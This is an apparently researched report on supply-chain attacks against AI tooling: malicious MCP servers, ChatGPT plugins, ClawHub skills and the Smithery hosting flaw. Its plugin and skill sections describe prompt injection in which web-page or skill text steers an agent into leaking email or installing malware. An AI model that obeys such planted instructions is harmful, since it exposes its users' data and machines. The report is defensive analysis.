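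Even the downloads may not represent many people. Tenable's *Download pumping* describes an experiment in which mirrors and scanners downloaded every new version of a test package 100 to 150 times with no human involved. postmark-mcp went through about 18 versions in three days. At 100 automatic downloads each, that would be 1,800, more than the 1,643 npm recorded in total. Tenable ran its test in 2026 and the rate may have been lower a year earlier, but machines probably still accounted for most of the downloads. ReversingLabs notes that the genuine project on GitHub had only two stars, and a ReversingLabs director suspects that the attack was a test. Koi, Snyk and Postmark name no victims, and there may have been only a few dozen or fewer.

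Postmark says the attacker built trust over 15 versions, which were released in about two days according to Snyk's timeline. That is much shorter than the period in Koi's warning that a tool can be "completely legitimate for months" before it turns malicious. A long version history still looks reassuring, and some attackers manufacture one. Tenable found that the publishers of another npm package, ambar-src, uploaded 428 harmless versions in two hours and added malware three days later.

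### Why removal from npm did not clean installed copies

Koi sells a service that monitors packages for changes in behaviour, and the service flagged version 1.0.16. Koi's researchers examined the code and wrote to the developer, who deleted the package from npm without replying. Koi published its findings on 25 September.

Deleting a package from npm stops new downloads, but as Snyk explains, an installed copy keeps running until its owner uninstalls it and changes the host's configuration. Anyone with an affected version also had to search their mail logs for the outside address and replace any password or key that had passed through the server. Many of the 1,500 weekly downloads were of harmless versions, so Koi's claim that every one was still compromised can't be right.

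On 26 September, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) added the package to a public database of malicious software that scanners can check. Scanners can still miss the package if the host starts it through npx, as they can with the archived reference servers.

### Precedents in the package registries

Attacks on npm and on PyPI, the main Python registry, have a longer history, and postmark-mcp resembles some of them more than others.

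In 2018, the maintainer of event-stream, a popular but neglected npm package, handed it to a stranger. *A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries* (2021) dates the stranger's offer of help to July of that year. The new maintainer used the package to get malicious code into Copay, a bitcoin wallet that depended on it indirectly. The publisher of postmark-mcp, by contrast, seems to have been the same throughout. *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages* (2022) mentions earlier attackers who published a useful package themselves, got a popular project to depend on it, and only then released a malicious version.

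Typosquatting relies on users confusing two names. An imitation of the Python package jellyfish, spelled with a capital I in place of the first l, stole users' login and encryption keys and stayed on PyPI for a year before anyone noticed. postmark-mcp was harder to spot because it had exactly the right name. In June 2026, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026), somebody did much the same with an npm package called mcp-server-github, to catch people who wanted the official server. The official package's name starts with "@modelcontextprotocol/", a prefix that only its owner can publish under, but this helps only users who know to look for it.

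Dependency confusion, which the researcher Alex Birsan made public in 2021, exploits how software turns a name into a package, so the user doesn't have to misread anything. When a company keeps an internal package in a private registry, an attacker can publish a package with the same name and a higher version number in a public one. The company's installation software may then choose the public package because it looks newer. Something similar happened with postmark-mcp, where a developer who read about the server on GitHub and then installed it from npm by name got the impostor's copy.

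Attackers can also publish under a victim's own account. The Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through npm in the same month as postmark-mcp, stole credentials from developers who installed an infected package, then used them to publish infected versions of those developers' own packages. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* reports that a separate attack shortly before had hijacked 18 packages, including debug and chalk, and that the official MCP TypeScript SDK depends indirectly on such packages. In June 2026, attackers took over one maintainer's account at Mastra, a framework for building AI agents, and poisoned more than 140 packages. Microsoft (2026) found that the poisoned versions pulled in an imitation of a popular date library, so the attack combined a stolen account with typosquatting.

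### What the registries' safeguards leave open

The registries and their users have adopted several safeguards over the years, and GitHub, which owns npm, announced stricter login and publishing rules after the attacks of September 2025. They would have helped unevenly against postmark-mcp:

| Safeguard | What it does | Effect on postmark-mcp |
|---|---|---|
| Lockfile | Fixes the version and digital fingerprint of every package a project installs | Keeps existing users on a harmless version until they update |
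| Provenance record | States, with a signature, which source repository and build produced a package | Helps only users who check that the repository is Postmark's |
| Trusted publishing | Lets an approved build process release a package without a long-lived credential | None |
| Mandatory two-factor login | Requires a second proof of identity from publishers | None |
| Waiting period | Refuses versions younger than a set number of days | Helps only if the wait is longer than about eight days |

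Two-factor login and trusted publishing help prevent attackers from hijacking an honest publisher's account. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) observes that GitHub's changes don't address people installing an impostor package. The impostor used their own account, so they would have passed every login check.

Trusted publishing and provenance records also depend on the source repository being sound. Datadog Security Labs traced a 2026 attack in which malicious code entered a project's GitHub repository and reached its npm packages from there. A provenance record for such a package would be accurate, because it would name the real repository, even though that repository contained the malicious code.

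A lockfile prevents unexpected changes, but it doesn't help if the first version installed is already malicious. Someone who first installed postmark-mcp on 18 September would have locked in the malicious version.

Tenable recommends waiting three or four days before installing a new release, reasoning that researchers usually catch malicious packages within a couple of days. This is sensible for ordinary malware, and npm has begun to support such checks. But Koi published its findings eight days after the malicious release, so a user who followed the advice would still have installed it. Detection may have taken longer because a single extra recipient looks much less suspicious than a program that searches for passwords. A longer wait also delays security fixes unless the user makes an exception for them.

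### Where the comparison with packages breaks down

All these safeguards depend on changes arriving as new packages. The operator of a remote MCP server can change its code without releasing a package, so users have no version to pin or file to inspect. If postmark-mcp had been a remote server, Koi's service would have had no version 1.0.16 to flag.

An MCP server can also do harm with text alone, as in the WhatsApp demonstration. *MCPGuard* (2025) notes that signatures and fingerprints can validate code in a traditional supply chain, but that MCP requires neither signed versions nor a record of changes. Text can be fingerprinted as easily as code, but *MCPThreatHive* (2026) notes that the protocol offers no way to pin a tool description, so a server that passed an audit may later behave quite differently. A proposal for signed tool definitions was not added to the specification in 2025.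 Clients can't rely on the protocol's change notices, because a malicious operator has reason to withhold them.

A fingerprint would also cover only the tool descriptions. Tool results cannot be pinned because they are supposed to differ from one call to the next. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) demonstrates the danger with a remote server whose replies present malicious instructions as company policy.

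### A census of silent changes

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined how often servers change after publication. It used every entry in the official MCP registry, collected in August 2026, which covered 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, it compared each version with the next (37,160 pairs) and checked for changes to the server's registry description, its packages, and the address of any remote server.

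Just over half of these servers (51.1%) changed at least one of the three, and 40.6% had what Kraishan calls a silent change, where the names stay the same but the meaning or destination changes. The second figure is less alarming than it sounds, because any rewrite of the description counts, even to correct a typo, and 36.4% of the servers had rewritten theirs. That description is only the server's summary in the catalogue. The registry doesn't store tool descriptions, so the census could not detect the kind of change that the WhatsApp demonstration used.

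More worryingly, 370 of the 8,900 servers (4.2%) moved their remote address to a different host while keeping their name. Kraishan doesn't claim that any of these moves were malicious and expects that most were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a company that changed its hosting provider from an attacker who took over the listing. The 4.2% also understates how common moves were among servers with a remote address, because many of the 8,900 had none. Only 35.9% of all version records include one. If the same share holds for these servers, about 12% of those with a remote address moved it. However, a client that saved the old address when the user installed the server would keep using it, so a move affects only new users and clients that look the name up again.

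Kraishan also found that half of the servers that changed did so on the day they first appeared, and concludes that an install-time review typically describes a server that has already changed. That conclusion doesn't follow, because developers often correct a new release within hours, when hardly anyone has installed it. The census doesn't measure how often a server changes after a user approves it, which is what matters to that user.

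Servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a serious security finding in Kraishan's scan of their source code. The changes did not necessarily cause the problems, and Kraishan attributes both to careless development. Only 56% of the 294 scanner findings that Kraishan checked by hand were real.

The same scan found no tool poisoning in 14,353 servers, from which Kraishan calculates that at most 0.027% of servers are poisoned. That limit is too low, because the scanner looks for poisoning in tool descriptions and could extract those from only 4,238 code repositories. The same formula applied to 4,238 gives a limit of about 0.09%, or roughly one in 1,100. The scanner could also have missed disguised instructions and text that a remote server sends only while running. Still, tool poisoning, the attack that dominates research on MCP, seems to be very rare in the official registry,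 at least in its obvious form.

### Pinned servers that still changed

Pinning postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would have protected users from its publisher's malicious update. But a server usually depends on dozens of other packages, and pinning the server doesn't necessarily pin those. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports that on an administrator's workstation in the lab of Corelight, a network security company, a server pinned to one exact release ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks, though nobody touched its configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed versions, including a cryptography library and the MCP SDK.

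The cause was the launcher, uvx, which downloads and runs Python packages much as npx does for npm packages. The server's developers had provided a lockfile, but uvx ignored it and used the package's looser list of requirements. Whenever uvx rebuilt the server's environment, it fetched whatever versions PyPI offered that day.

A hijacked version of one of those packages may be available for only minutes or hours before somebody removes it, so frequent rebuilding raises the chance of installing it. The servers on this workstation also had a lot of access, making more than 1,600 connections in one week to 11 management systems, including the firewall. Corelight did not find a malicious package among the changes, but in June 2026 a variant of Shai-Hulud on PyPI attacked packages with MCP-related names and targeted the keys of AI coding assistants.

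Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry at every launch, or at every installation or build. The sample is small and Corelight chose it, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. James Lagermann, who led the work, says that every administrator he has spoken to used at least one such server, but administrators who discuss this with a security company are not a random sample.

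Corelight froze the dependencies of five servers by installing them once from complete lockfiles and turning off update checks. It then started the servers 457 times over two weeks, and no package changed. But frozen software also misses fixes. When the team froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions uvx would have fetched that day, and some of them mattered for security. The same automatic updates that could deliver a hijacked package would also have delivered September's fix for the Python SDK's login flaw. Lagermann checks his own servers for known vulnerabilities every night and updates the affected ones the next morning, but most users of a calendar server won't do that much work.

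### Fake servers on GitHub

Many MCP servers never pass through a package registry, because users copy them straight from GitHub. In *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (The Hacker News, 3 December 2026), the security company Apiiro describes two servers that posed as helpers for traders on the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. Both installed Windows malware that steals data and, when the user copies a cryptocurrency address to make a payment, replaces it on the clipboard with one of the attackers' own.

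postmark-mcp did its damage when an agent sent an email. These servers started their malware as soon as the host launched them, before the agent had called any tool, so a prompt asking the user to approve a tool call would have come too late. As with the STDIO dispute, the harm comes from starting the program at all.

The 23 addresses built into the malware had received about $49,900 since February. This total doesn't measure victims' losses, since some of the money may have come from elsewhere and the stealer may have caused losses that never passed through these addresses. Apiiro did not say how many victims there were. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) dates Apiiro's original report to 26 November and reports that the operation had 36 live repositories at the time.

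The attackers drew users in by making their projects look popular. One of their repositories came first in 18 of 54 searches that a developer might plausibly run on GitHub. Of 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or commented on the projects, 1,222 appeared to be fakes created in batches, and a bot had written nearly all of the 26,511 code changes. Even without deliberate faking, stars are a poor guide to a server's security. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's stars and the number of security findings in its code.

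Earlier campaigns were larger. Island, another security company, counted about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, more than 800 of which posed as MCP servers or agent skills in a wave that peaked in April 2026. Public AI catalogues contained more than 600 listings for these fake servers and skills. Straiker had already found a fake server for the Oura health-tracking ring in legitimate MCP registries, backed by a network of fake GitHub accounts. A catalogue listing therefore gives little assurance unless someone has vetted the code.

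The two servers Apiiro described were also harder for ordinary tools to catch than postmark-mcp, because package scanners don't examine a repository that a user has copied by hand. Apiiro has published rules for detecting the malware on a machine, but they help only after someone has run it.

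## Add-on stores: ChatGPT plugins and ClawHub skills

The operator of an add-on store can check each add-on before users install it and withdraw any that prove harmful. OpenAI's ChatGPT plugin store, which ran from 2023 to 2024, listed only plugins the company had approved. ClawHub, a store for the AI agent OpenClaw, started with almost no checks. By early February 2026, when it held fewer than 3,000 add-ons, more than one in ten were malicious.

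### How one plugin triggered another

ChatGPT plugins connected the model to services run by outside developers, such as travel sites. OpenAI launched the platform in March 2023, according to WinBuzzer (2023), and began releasing it to the public on 12 May. Within a week, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that text fetched by one plugin could make ChatGPT use another.

Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* describes the tests. In the first, ChatGPT opened a web page and followed instructions in its text to start a flight search with the Expedia plugin. A flight search does little harm, so Rehberger next chose a more powerful plugin, Zapier, which could read a user's email. He put instructions on a web page and had ChatGPT open it with WebPilot, a browsing plugin. Following them, ChatGPT used Zapier to fetch the latest email, summarized it, and added the summary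 to a web address on a server he controlled. When WebPilot opened that address, the server received the summary.

Willison (2023) called it the first working attack he had seen that stole private data through plugins. Both plugins worked as their developers intended, so reviewing either one alone would not have revealed the problem.

Zapier responded quickly by requiring users to confirm such actions while logged in. Rehberger notes that the login matters because an attacker could tell ChatGPT to click a plain confirmation link in the chat. The fix covered only Zapier. Rehberger also recommended that ChatGPT not let one plugin invoke another by default, which would have protected users of every plugin.

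Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* counts 445 approved plugins, 51 of which used OAuth and so could probably act on a user's accounts. Rehberger then tried a few of these 51 and found more with the same weakness. One was Chat with Code, which a malicious web page could use to make a victim's private GitHub repositories public. Rehberger suspected that OpenAI wasn't enforcing its own review rules. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* reports that OpenAI later withdrew Chat with Code.

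### Sign-in flaws and the end of plugins

In March 2024, Salt Labs, the research arm of Salt Security, reported three flaws in how users installed ChatGPT plugins and signed in to them. The first was in ChatGPT itself. According to Vulners, ChatGPT did not check whether the user had started a plugin installation, so an attacker could trick a user into installing a plugin of the attacker's choice and collect whatever the user shared with it.

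The second flaw was in PluginLab, whose software several plugins used. One of these plugins, AskTheCode, connected ChatGPT to GitHub. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker could take over a victim's GitHub account without the victim clicking anything. The third flaw was that several plugins did not check where a login code was going. If a user clicked an attacker's link, the attacker could take over the account they used with the plugin.

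Salt Labs reported the flaws to OpenAI in July 2023 and to the plugin developers in September, according to SC Media, and all were fixed before publication. The researchers told TechTarget that they had seen no evidence of attacks.

The first flaw shows a weakness of central control. It was in OpenAI's own installation process, so it would have exposed ChatGPT's users however carefully OpenAI had reviewed the plugins in its store. But one correction by OpenAI protected all of them, and nobody had to install an update.

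OpenAI stopped new plugin installations and new conversations with existing plugins on 19 March 2024. It had replaced plugins with custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT for particular purposes, which reach outside services through a feature called Actions. The closure looks like a product change rather than a response to Salt Labs, whose findings OpenAI had already dealt with. OpenAI could shut down the whole system, including developers' working plugins, because every plugin call went through ChatGPT.

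### What a skill is and how it can do harm

OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own machines, and ClawHub is where they find skills for it. An agent skill is a folder containing a file of instructions, called SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts or reference material. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent first sees a short description of each skill and loads the full instructions when a task seems to call for them. Of the 67,453 ClawHub skills the paper examined, only about 10% contained code files.

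A skill without code can still be dangerous. Its instructions may say that summarizing a video requires a helper program and link to malware. An agent that can run commands may then install the program itself or ask the user to, without any malfunction in the agent or the computer. Developers can train a model to be suspicious of instructions in a calendar invitation, but users install a skill because they want the agent to follow its instructions. The agent would have to recognize that this particular instruction is harmful, which is hard because plenty of legitimate software also needs a helper program.

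Snyk (2026) points out that a skill inherits the agent's permissions, which on OpenClaw can include running commands, reading files and credentials, and sending messages. Most traditional packages, including postmark-mcp, also run without isolation, although Snyk contrasts skills with packages that "execute in isolated contexts". The bigger difference is that a skill's author can cause harm with ordinary sentences, which most malware scanners were not built to judge.

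Skills also follow a common specification, so the same folder can work in OpenClaw, Claude Code and Cursor. An attacker can therefore offer the same malicious skill to users of all three. Some attacks only work against one agent. For example, one ClawHub skill posed as a weather tool and stole the contents of OpenClaw's settings file, which a Claude Code user wouldn't have. But a fake helper program works equally well whichever agent recommends it.

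### The audits of early 2026

Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the start of February and found 341 malicious ones. An OpenClaw agent helped with the search, and the researcher Oren Yomtov checked every finding. Koi attributes 335 of the malicious skills to a single campaign it named ClawHavoc. These skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, video summarizers, updaters and the like, and their instructions required a "prerequisite" that was malware. On a Mac, the malware stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The Windows version also recorded what the user typed.

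Two of the other six were working search tools with a hidden backdoor that opened when someone ran a search. A reviewer who read only the installation instructions would have missed it.

Publishing a skill took only a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account, so attackers could easily upload many malicious ones. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites a count of 1,184 malicious skills from twelve accounts by 5 February, including 677 from one account. Koi had found only 824 by 16 February, so the two teams must have counted differently.

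Snyk's audit, also published on 5 February, covered 3,984 skills from ClawHub and another store, skills.sh. Its scanner checked for eight kinds of problem, three of which counted as critical: prompt injection, malicious code and suspicious downloads. The others were careless handling of credentials, exposed secrets, reading third-party content, unverifiable dependencies and direct access to money. The scanner found a critical problem in 534 skills (13.4%) and a problem of any kind in 1,467 (36.8%). Human reviewers then confirmed 76 skills as malicious.

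Both figures in Snyk's headline for these results, "Prompt Injection in 36%, 1467 Malicious Payloads", are wrong. The 1,467 includes skills that only fetch web pages or store a password carelessly, and Snyk's own table puts prompt injection at 2.6% of ClawHub skills. But the count of 76 is probably too low, because people reviewed only some of the skills.

Later studies looked at far more skills. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports a count by the antivirus company ESET, and *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a study that confirmed from their behaviour that skills were malicious.

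| Source | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | over 10,700 | 824 | about 7.7% |
| Snyk, 5 February | 3,984 | 76 confirmed | 1.9% |
| ESET, in Expert Insights | about 900,000 | over 3,000 | about 0.3% |
| Study cited in *SKILLLITE* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.2% |
| ClawHub's own verdicts, in Koc and colleagues, 31 May | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |

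The studies covered different stores and used different tests, and ClawHub had deleted many malicious skills by May, so the falling percentages do not show that skills became 40 times safer. The share of malicious skills is also a poor measure of danger to users, because it depends on how many copies attackers upload. The 341 malicious skills Koi found came from only four groups. If each group had published one skill, the rate would have been about 0.1%.

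Nobody seems to know how many people these skills harmed. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that one variant had nearly 100 installations and was still available after ClawHub removed the original.

*MalSkillBench* (2026) analysed 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 (86.3%) used a fake prerequisite. It concludes that most of the sample was ordinary supply-chain abuse adapted to skills and came from a few large campaigns.

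### The checks ClawHub added

ClawHub first responded by letting users report skills. On 7 February it began sending every skill to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through dozens of antivirus engines. According to OpenClaw, VirusTotal looks up the skill's digital fingerprint, and if it has no earlier analysis, a language model reads the whole skill and summarizes what it does. ClawHub automatically approves skills judged benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan daily in case a verdict changes. OpenClaw said the scanning was "not a silver bullet", since harmful instructions in ordinary language may not match any known malware.

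By the end of May, ClawHub had its own review system, ClawScan, in which a language model reviews results from three scanners and information about the publisher. VirusTotal looks mainly for known malware, a second scanner searches for risky patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector assesses what a skill's instructions would let an agent do. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, found that the three scanners rarely flagged the same skills. Of the 35,600 skills that at least one scanner flagged, only 468 were flagged by all three.

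Some of this disagreement is unavoidable. SkillSpector flagged nearly half the store and VirusTotal about 8%, so even if SkillSpector had flagged everything VirusTotal did, the overlap would have been only 16% of the skills that either flagged. The actual overlap was 9.4%. VirusTotal and the pattern scanner flagged similar numbers of skills, so their overlap of just 6.5% is stronger evidence of disagreement. SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 206 skills that ClawScan judged malicious, while VirusTotal flagged 150. Koc and colleagues conclude that a store needs several kinds of scanner. Their data support this but can't show which scanner was right, because a language model, not people, made the final verdicts.

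ClawScan labelled another 25,504 skills, 37.8% of the store, as suspicious. One was a genuine skill for controlling Roku televisions, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, but it didn't properly disclose other ways of sending it commands. A label like this is accurate, but users who see warnings on more than a third of all skills will probably learn to ignore them.

### What got through

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. Two used the same fake-prerequisite trick as ClawHavoc, more than three months after Koi had described it, and one of these had passed the store's automated audit. A third hid its malware in a file so large that scanners skipped it. JFrog had publicly reported that skill in March, yet users could still download it in mid-May.

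The last two contained no conventional malware. One was presented as a financial adviser, but it made the agent fetch a list of products from the publisher's server and recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time without updating the skill. The other got users' agents to pool cryptocurrency so that its operator could buy a new token cheaply before everyone else. Such schemes are hard for a scanner to catch because recommending a product or making a payment can be what a user wants. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

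Unit 42 doesn't claim that the five malicious skills it found, in a store of tens of thousands, are the only ones. In August, Zenity (2026) announced dozens more in public registries, which it found by running skills in a contained environment. Scanners that read a skill's files without running it had missed them. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* adds that attackers had copied existing skills and inserted malicious code later, and that one family had reached 1.7 million downloads. As with npm, the download count could be far higher than the number of people affected.

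The problem continued into November. *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* (Zahn) describes a campaign called TrojanPony that had been distributing fake copies of popular skills since July. One fake was still listed on skills.sh after passing three security scans. *TrojanPony Campaign Uses Notepad++ Updater to Spread MopsStealer* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that researchers found the campaign's code in 487 public GitHub repositories.

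### Who can check, and who can withdraw

ClawHub now has a gatekeeper too, but has less control over installed skills than OpenAI had over installed plugins. OpenAI could disconnect a plugin from every user at once. When ClawHub deletes a skill, installed copies remain, as they did with postmark-mcp, and so does any malware they brought in. ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* warns that instructions a skill has written into an agent's memory may survive even after the user removes the skill.

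One advantage of skills over plugins is that users can read them. A plugin, like a remote MCP server, ran on its developer's machines, where neither users nor OpenAI's reviewers could inspect it. Anyone can open a skill's SKILL.md file and keep the version they have read. This works only if the skill's folder contains all of its instructions. Snyk found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills fetch instructions or code from elsewhere while running, so their publishers can change what the skills do after a user or store has checked them.

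Few users will read every skill closely, so much of the checking is left to the stores, but no single store carries every skill. ClawHub's 67,453 skills amount to about 7% of the 900,000 that ESET analysed. ESET's total may include many duplicates, but a skill that ClawHub rejects can still reach the same agents through another store or a GitHub repository.

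## Where servers are listed and hosted: Smithery and the surveys

Users find MCP servers in catalogues, much as they find skills in stores. Some of these catalogues also run the servers they list. In June 2025, researchers at the security company GitGuardian found a flaw in one of them, Smithery, that gave them control of more than 3,000 hosted applications. They published their account in October, four months after Smithery fixed the flaw.

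### One credential for 3,000 applications

Smithery is a registry that also hosts remote servers, so people don't have to run their own. A developer puts a server's code on GitHub with a configuration file. Smithery builds the code into a container image (a package with everything the program needs to run), starts it on a cloud company's machines and lets users connect to it.

Smithery's build machine therefore processes files from strangers. One setting in the configuration file specified the folder to build from, and Smithery didn't check that this folder was inside the developer's own repository. Security researchers call this kind of flaw path traversal, because it lets someone reach files outside the folder they should be confined to. GitGuardian's researchers submitted their own server, pointed the setting outside their repository, and could then read files from the build account's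 home directory.

One file contained a token for Fly.io, the cloud company that ran Smithery's containers. The build machine used it to access Fly.io's image store, but Fly.io uses the same type of token to control machines. Each token's access depends on the permissions of the identity behind it, and this one could be used for both purposes. Anyone holding it could run code on any of 3,243 applications, most of which were hosted MCP servers and some of which were parts of Smithery's own service.

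The researchers confirmed this with a harmless command on one server. They then recorded the traffic reaching a server and found a client's API key (a fixed password for a program) in one request. An attacker could have done the same on the other servers. GitGuardian estimates that this could have exposed thousands of clients' secrets for hundreds of services, but it counted applications rather than clients, and some applications may have had no users.

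GitGuardian discovered the flaw on 10 June and reported it on 13 June, once it had a complete demonstration. Smithery acknowledged the report the same day, replaced the credential and released a partial fix on 14 June, and completed the fix on 15 June. GitGuardian says there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because an attacker who only copied incoming keys might have left few traces.

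### Sound servers on a shared platform

The attack didn't require a flaw in any of the hosted servers. Suppose a server has a 2% chance of a serious flaw over some period, and its hosting platform has a 1% chance. If the two are independent, the server's total risk is 1 − (0.98 × 0.99), or about 3%. A developer who removes every flaw from the server still faces the platform's 1% risk, and a platform failure can affect all its customers on the same day.

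A shared host has more control over its customers than a shared SDK does. The Python SDK's login flaw affected only applications that used the SDK in a particular way, whereas Smithery's credential worked on every application in the account. An attacker can also be a customer. As a hosting service grows, more people can submit files to its build machine, and a successful attacker can steal more.

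Central control made the repair quick, as with ChatGPT's plugins, and Smithery's customers didn't have to install anything. But if an attacker had already copied the clients' keys, the owners of those keys would have had to replace them one service at a time.

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) analysed about 5,200 open-source MCP servers and found that 88% need credentials and 53% rely on long-lived fixed ones. GitGuardian recommends OAuth tokens because their permissions can be narrower and a stolen token usually works for less time, but it concedes that OAuth is not a complete defence. In the 2025 attack on the sales-software company Salesloft, attackers used OAuth credentials that the company stored for its customers.

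Limiting the platform's own credential would have helped more. If the token had been restricted to the image store, the researchers could not have run code on the servers, even with the path check missing. If Smithery had built each submission in an environment without credentials, the researchers would not have found a token.

### What a listing guarantees

For its April 2026 report, OX Security tested whether registries would list a malicious server by submitting a harmless stand-in to 11 of them. Nine accepted it. OX Security later wrote that these nine did no review and that only GitHub's managed registry blocked the entry, which leaves the result at one registry unexplained.

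The test measured whether registries accept a submission, not how quickly they remove a harmful server after a complaint. A registry that scans only for known malware might accept a harmless program but still catch a real attack. Even so, nine acceptances out of 11 suggest that a listing is usually evidence of little more than a completed submission.

GitHub's registry is strict partly because it lists so few servers. The security company UpGuard counted about 57 there, all official, and more than 3,500 on Smithery, of which 92% were unverified. Someone who needs an unusual tool will probably have to look beyond GitHub's list. UpGuard also warns about registries with case-sensitive names, because a stranger can register "hubspot" alongside the genuine "HubSpot".

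The official MCP Registry, which the protocol's maintainers run separately from GitHub's, deals with part of this problem by checking that publishers control the names they publish under. A publisher has to log in to a GitHub account to use a name based on it, or prove control of an internet domain to use a name based on that domain. The impostor behind postmark-mcp could not have used a name based on Postmark's domain, but they could still have published the same code under a name they did control, and a user who didn't know which name to expect might have installed it.

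The official registry doesn't test how servers behave. It doesn't host their code, and Kraishan's census found that it doesn't store their tool descriptions either, so users can't use it to check what text a server will send to the model or what its code will do. TrendAI, a research group at the security company Trend Micro, therefore advises people to judge servers by their security controls and disregard popularity and verification status.

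Someone else can also take over the account name that a listing points to. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, examined four registries that only link to code hosted elsewhere, nearly always on GitHub. In 212 cases, the owner had deleted the GitHub account, so anyone could register its name and put different code at the listed address. In another 304, the owner had renamed the account, which allowed a similar takeover. These cases make up about 1% of the 52,539 listings. Li and Gao also found nine GitHub tokens that developers had published by mistake in configuration examples on the registry mcp.so. Five still worked, and an attacker could have used them to alter the developers' servers.

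The official registry is independent of those registries, but it also has stale links. Of its 21,643 servers, 2,548 (12%) pointed to repositories that Kraishan could no longer find. A stranger could not necessarily take over all of those addresses.

OX looked for a similar weakness in remote servers, and its researcher Moshe Siman Tov Bustan describes the results in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). The survey covered 15,465 servers listed in five registries. These servers shared 5,095 hostnames (the names computers use to find a server on the internet), of which about 117 (2.3%) no longer led anywhere. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. Anyone who registered one would receive requests from every agent still set up to use the old server, and could presumably also pass a check that they control the domain.

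Another 0.45% of the hostnames, about 23, used services that make a program on a personal computer reachable from the internet. OX also reports that 15.6% led to machines outside the United States, which isn't a security flaw, since a French company may well prefer a server in France. The 19 hostnames in China and 18 in Russia make up only 0.7% of the total, but a company with rules about where its data may go would want to know about them.

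Stricter review when servers are listed would help less with remote servers than with local ones because, as Siman Tov Bustan points out, a remote server can run entirely different code from the code in its public repository.

### How many servers are vulnerable

Several research teams have tried to measure how common unsafe servers are. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025), one of the earliest studies, examined 1,899 open-source servers. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* used AI to search more than 19,000 repositories. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, October 2026) reported 253 vulnerabilities after running servers in a laboratory and feeding them hostile inputs. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) used language models to analyse the code of more than 10,000 servers.

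| Study | Sample | Method | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 open-source servers | Automated code analysis | 7.2% had general vulnerabilities |
| Li and Gao | 67,057 entries in six registries, mid-2025 | Automated analysis of code and tool descriptions, in four of the six | 833 vulnerable servers, 18 with suspicious descriptions |
| Trend Micro | Over 19,000 repositories | AI search with further checks | Estimated 3.1% to 8.6% with exploitable flaws |
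| *Exposed by Design* | 414 live servers, July 2026 | Test requests over the internet | 68 reportable vulnerabilities, 91.8% of servers without OAuth |
| Kraishan | 14,353 servers in the official registry, August 2026 | Pattern matching, corrected with hand-checked samples | About 7.6% with a high-severity weakness |
| Ananto and colleagues | 273 servers | Hostile inputs in a laboratory | 253 vulnerabilities in 118 servers (43%) |
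| Zha and colleagues | 10,121 servers, collected April to July 2025 | Code analysis with language models | 27,123 reports, of which 124 of 150 checked were real |

### Why the rates differ

The studies count different things. Li and Gao's 833 are servers, the 68 and 253 are individual vulnerabilities, and Zha's 27,123 are unconfirmed reports, many of which can come from the same server. Zha and colleagues say their total does not measure how common vulnerabilities are. Of the checked reports, 83% proved real, but that rate may not apply to the whole collection because the checked sample may not be typical. Its 100 servers produced 150 reports, whereas the average for the whole collection would predict about 268. A few servers with very large numbers of reports could explain the gap.

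The rate also depends on which listings are counted. Dividing 833 by 67,057 gives 1.2%, but Li and Gao looked for vulnerable code only in the four registries with 52,539 listings, which raises the rate to 1.6%. Many listings have no working server behind them, which makes a registry look safer than its working servers are. According to Kraishan, *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* found that more than half of the projects in six marketplaces were invalid or of low value.

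The sample in *ToFu* is biased the other way, toward vulnerable servers. Ananto and colleagues started with 13,875 records and got 417 servers to execute at least one tool call. They kept only the 273 in which at least one tool accepted a hostile input and returned normally, which excluded some of the servers most likely to reject bad input. The 118 vulnerable servers are 43% of those 273 but 28% of all 417. The 28% may be too low, because many of the excluded servers needed a login or an outside service and the team could not test them properly.

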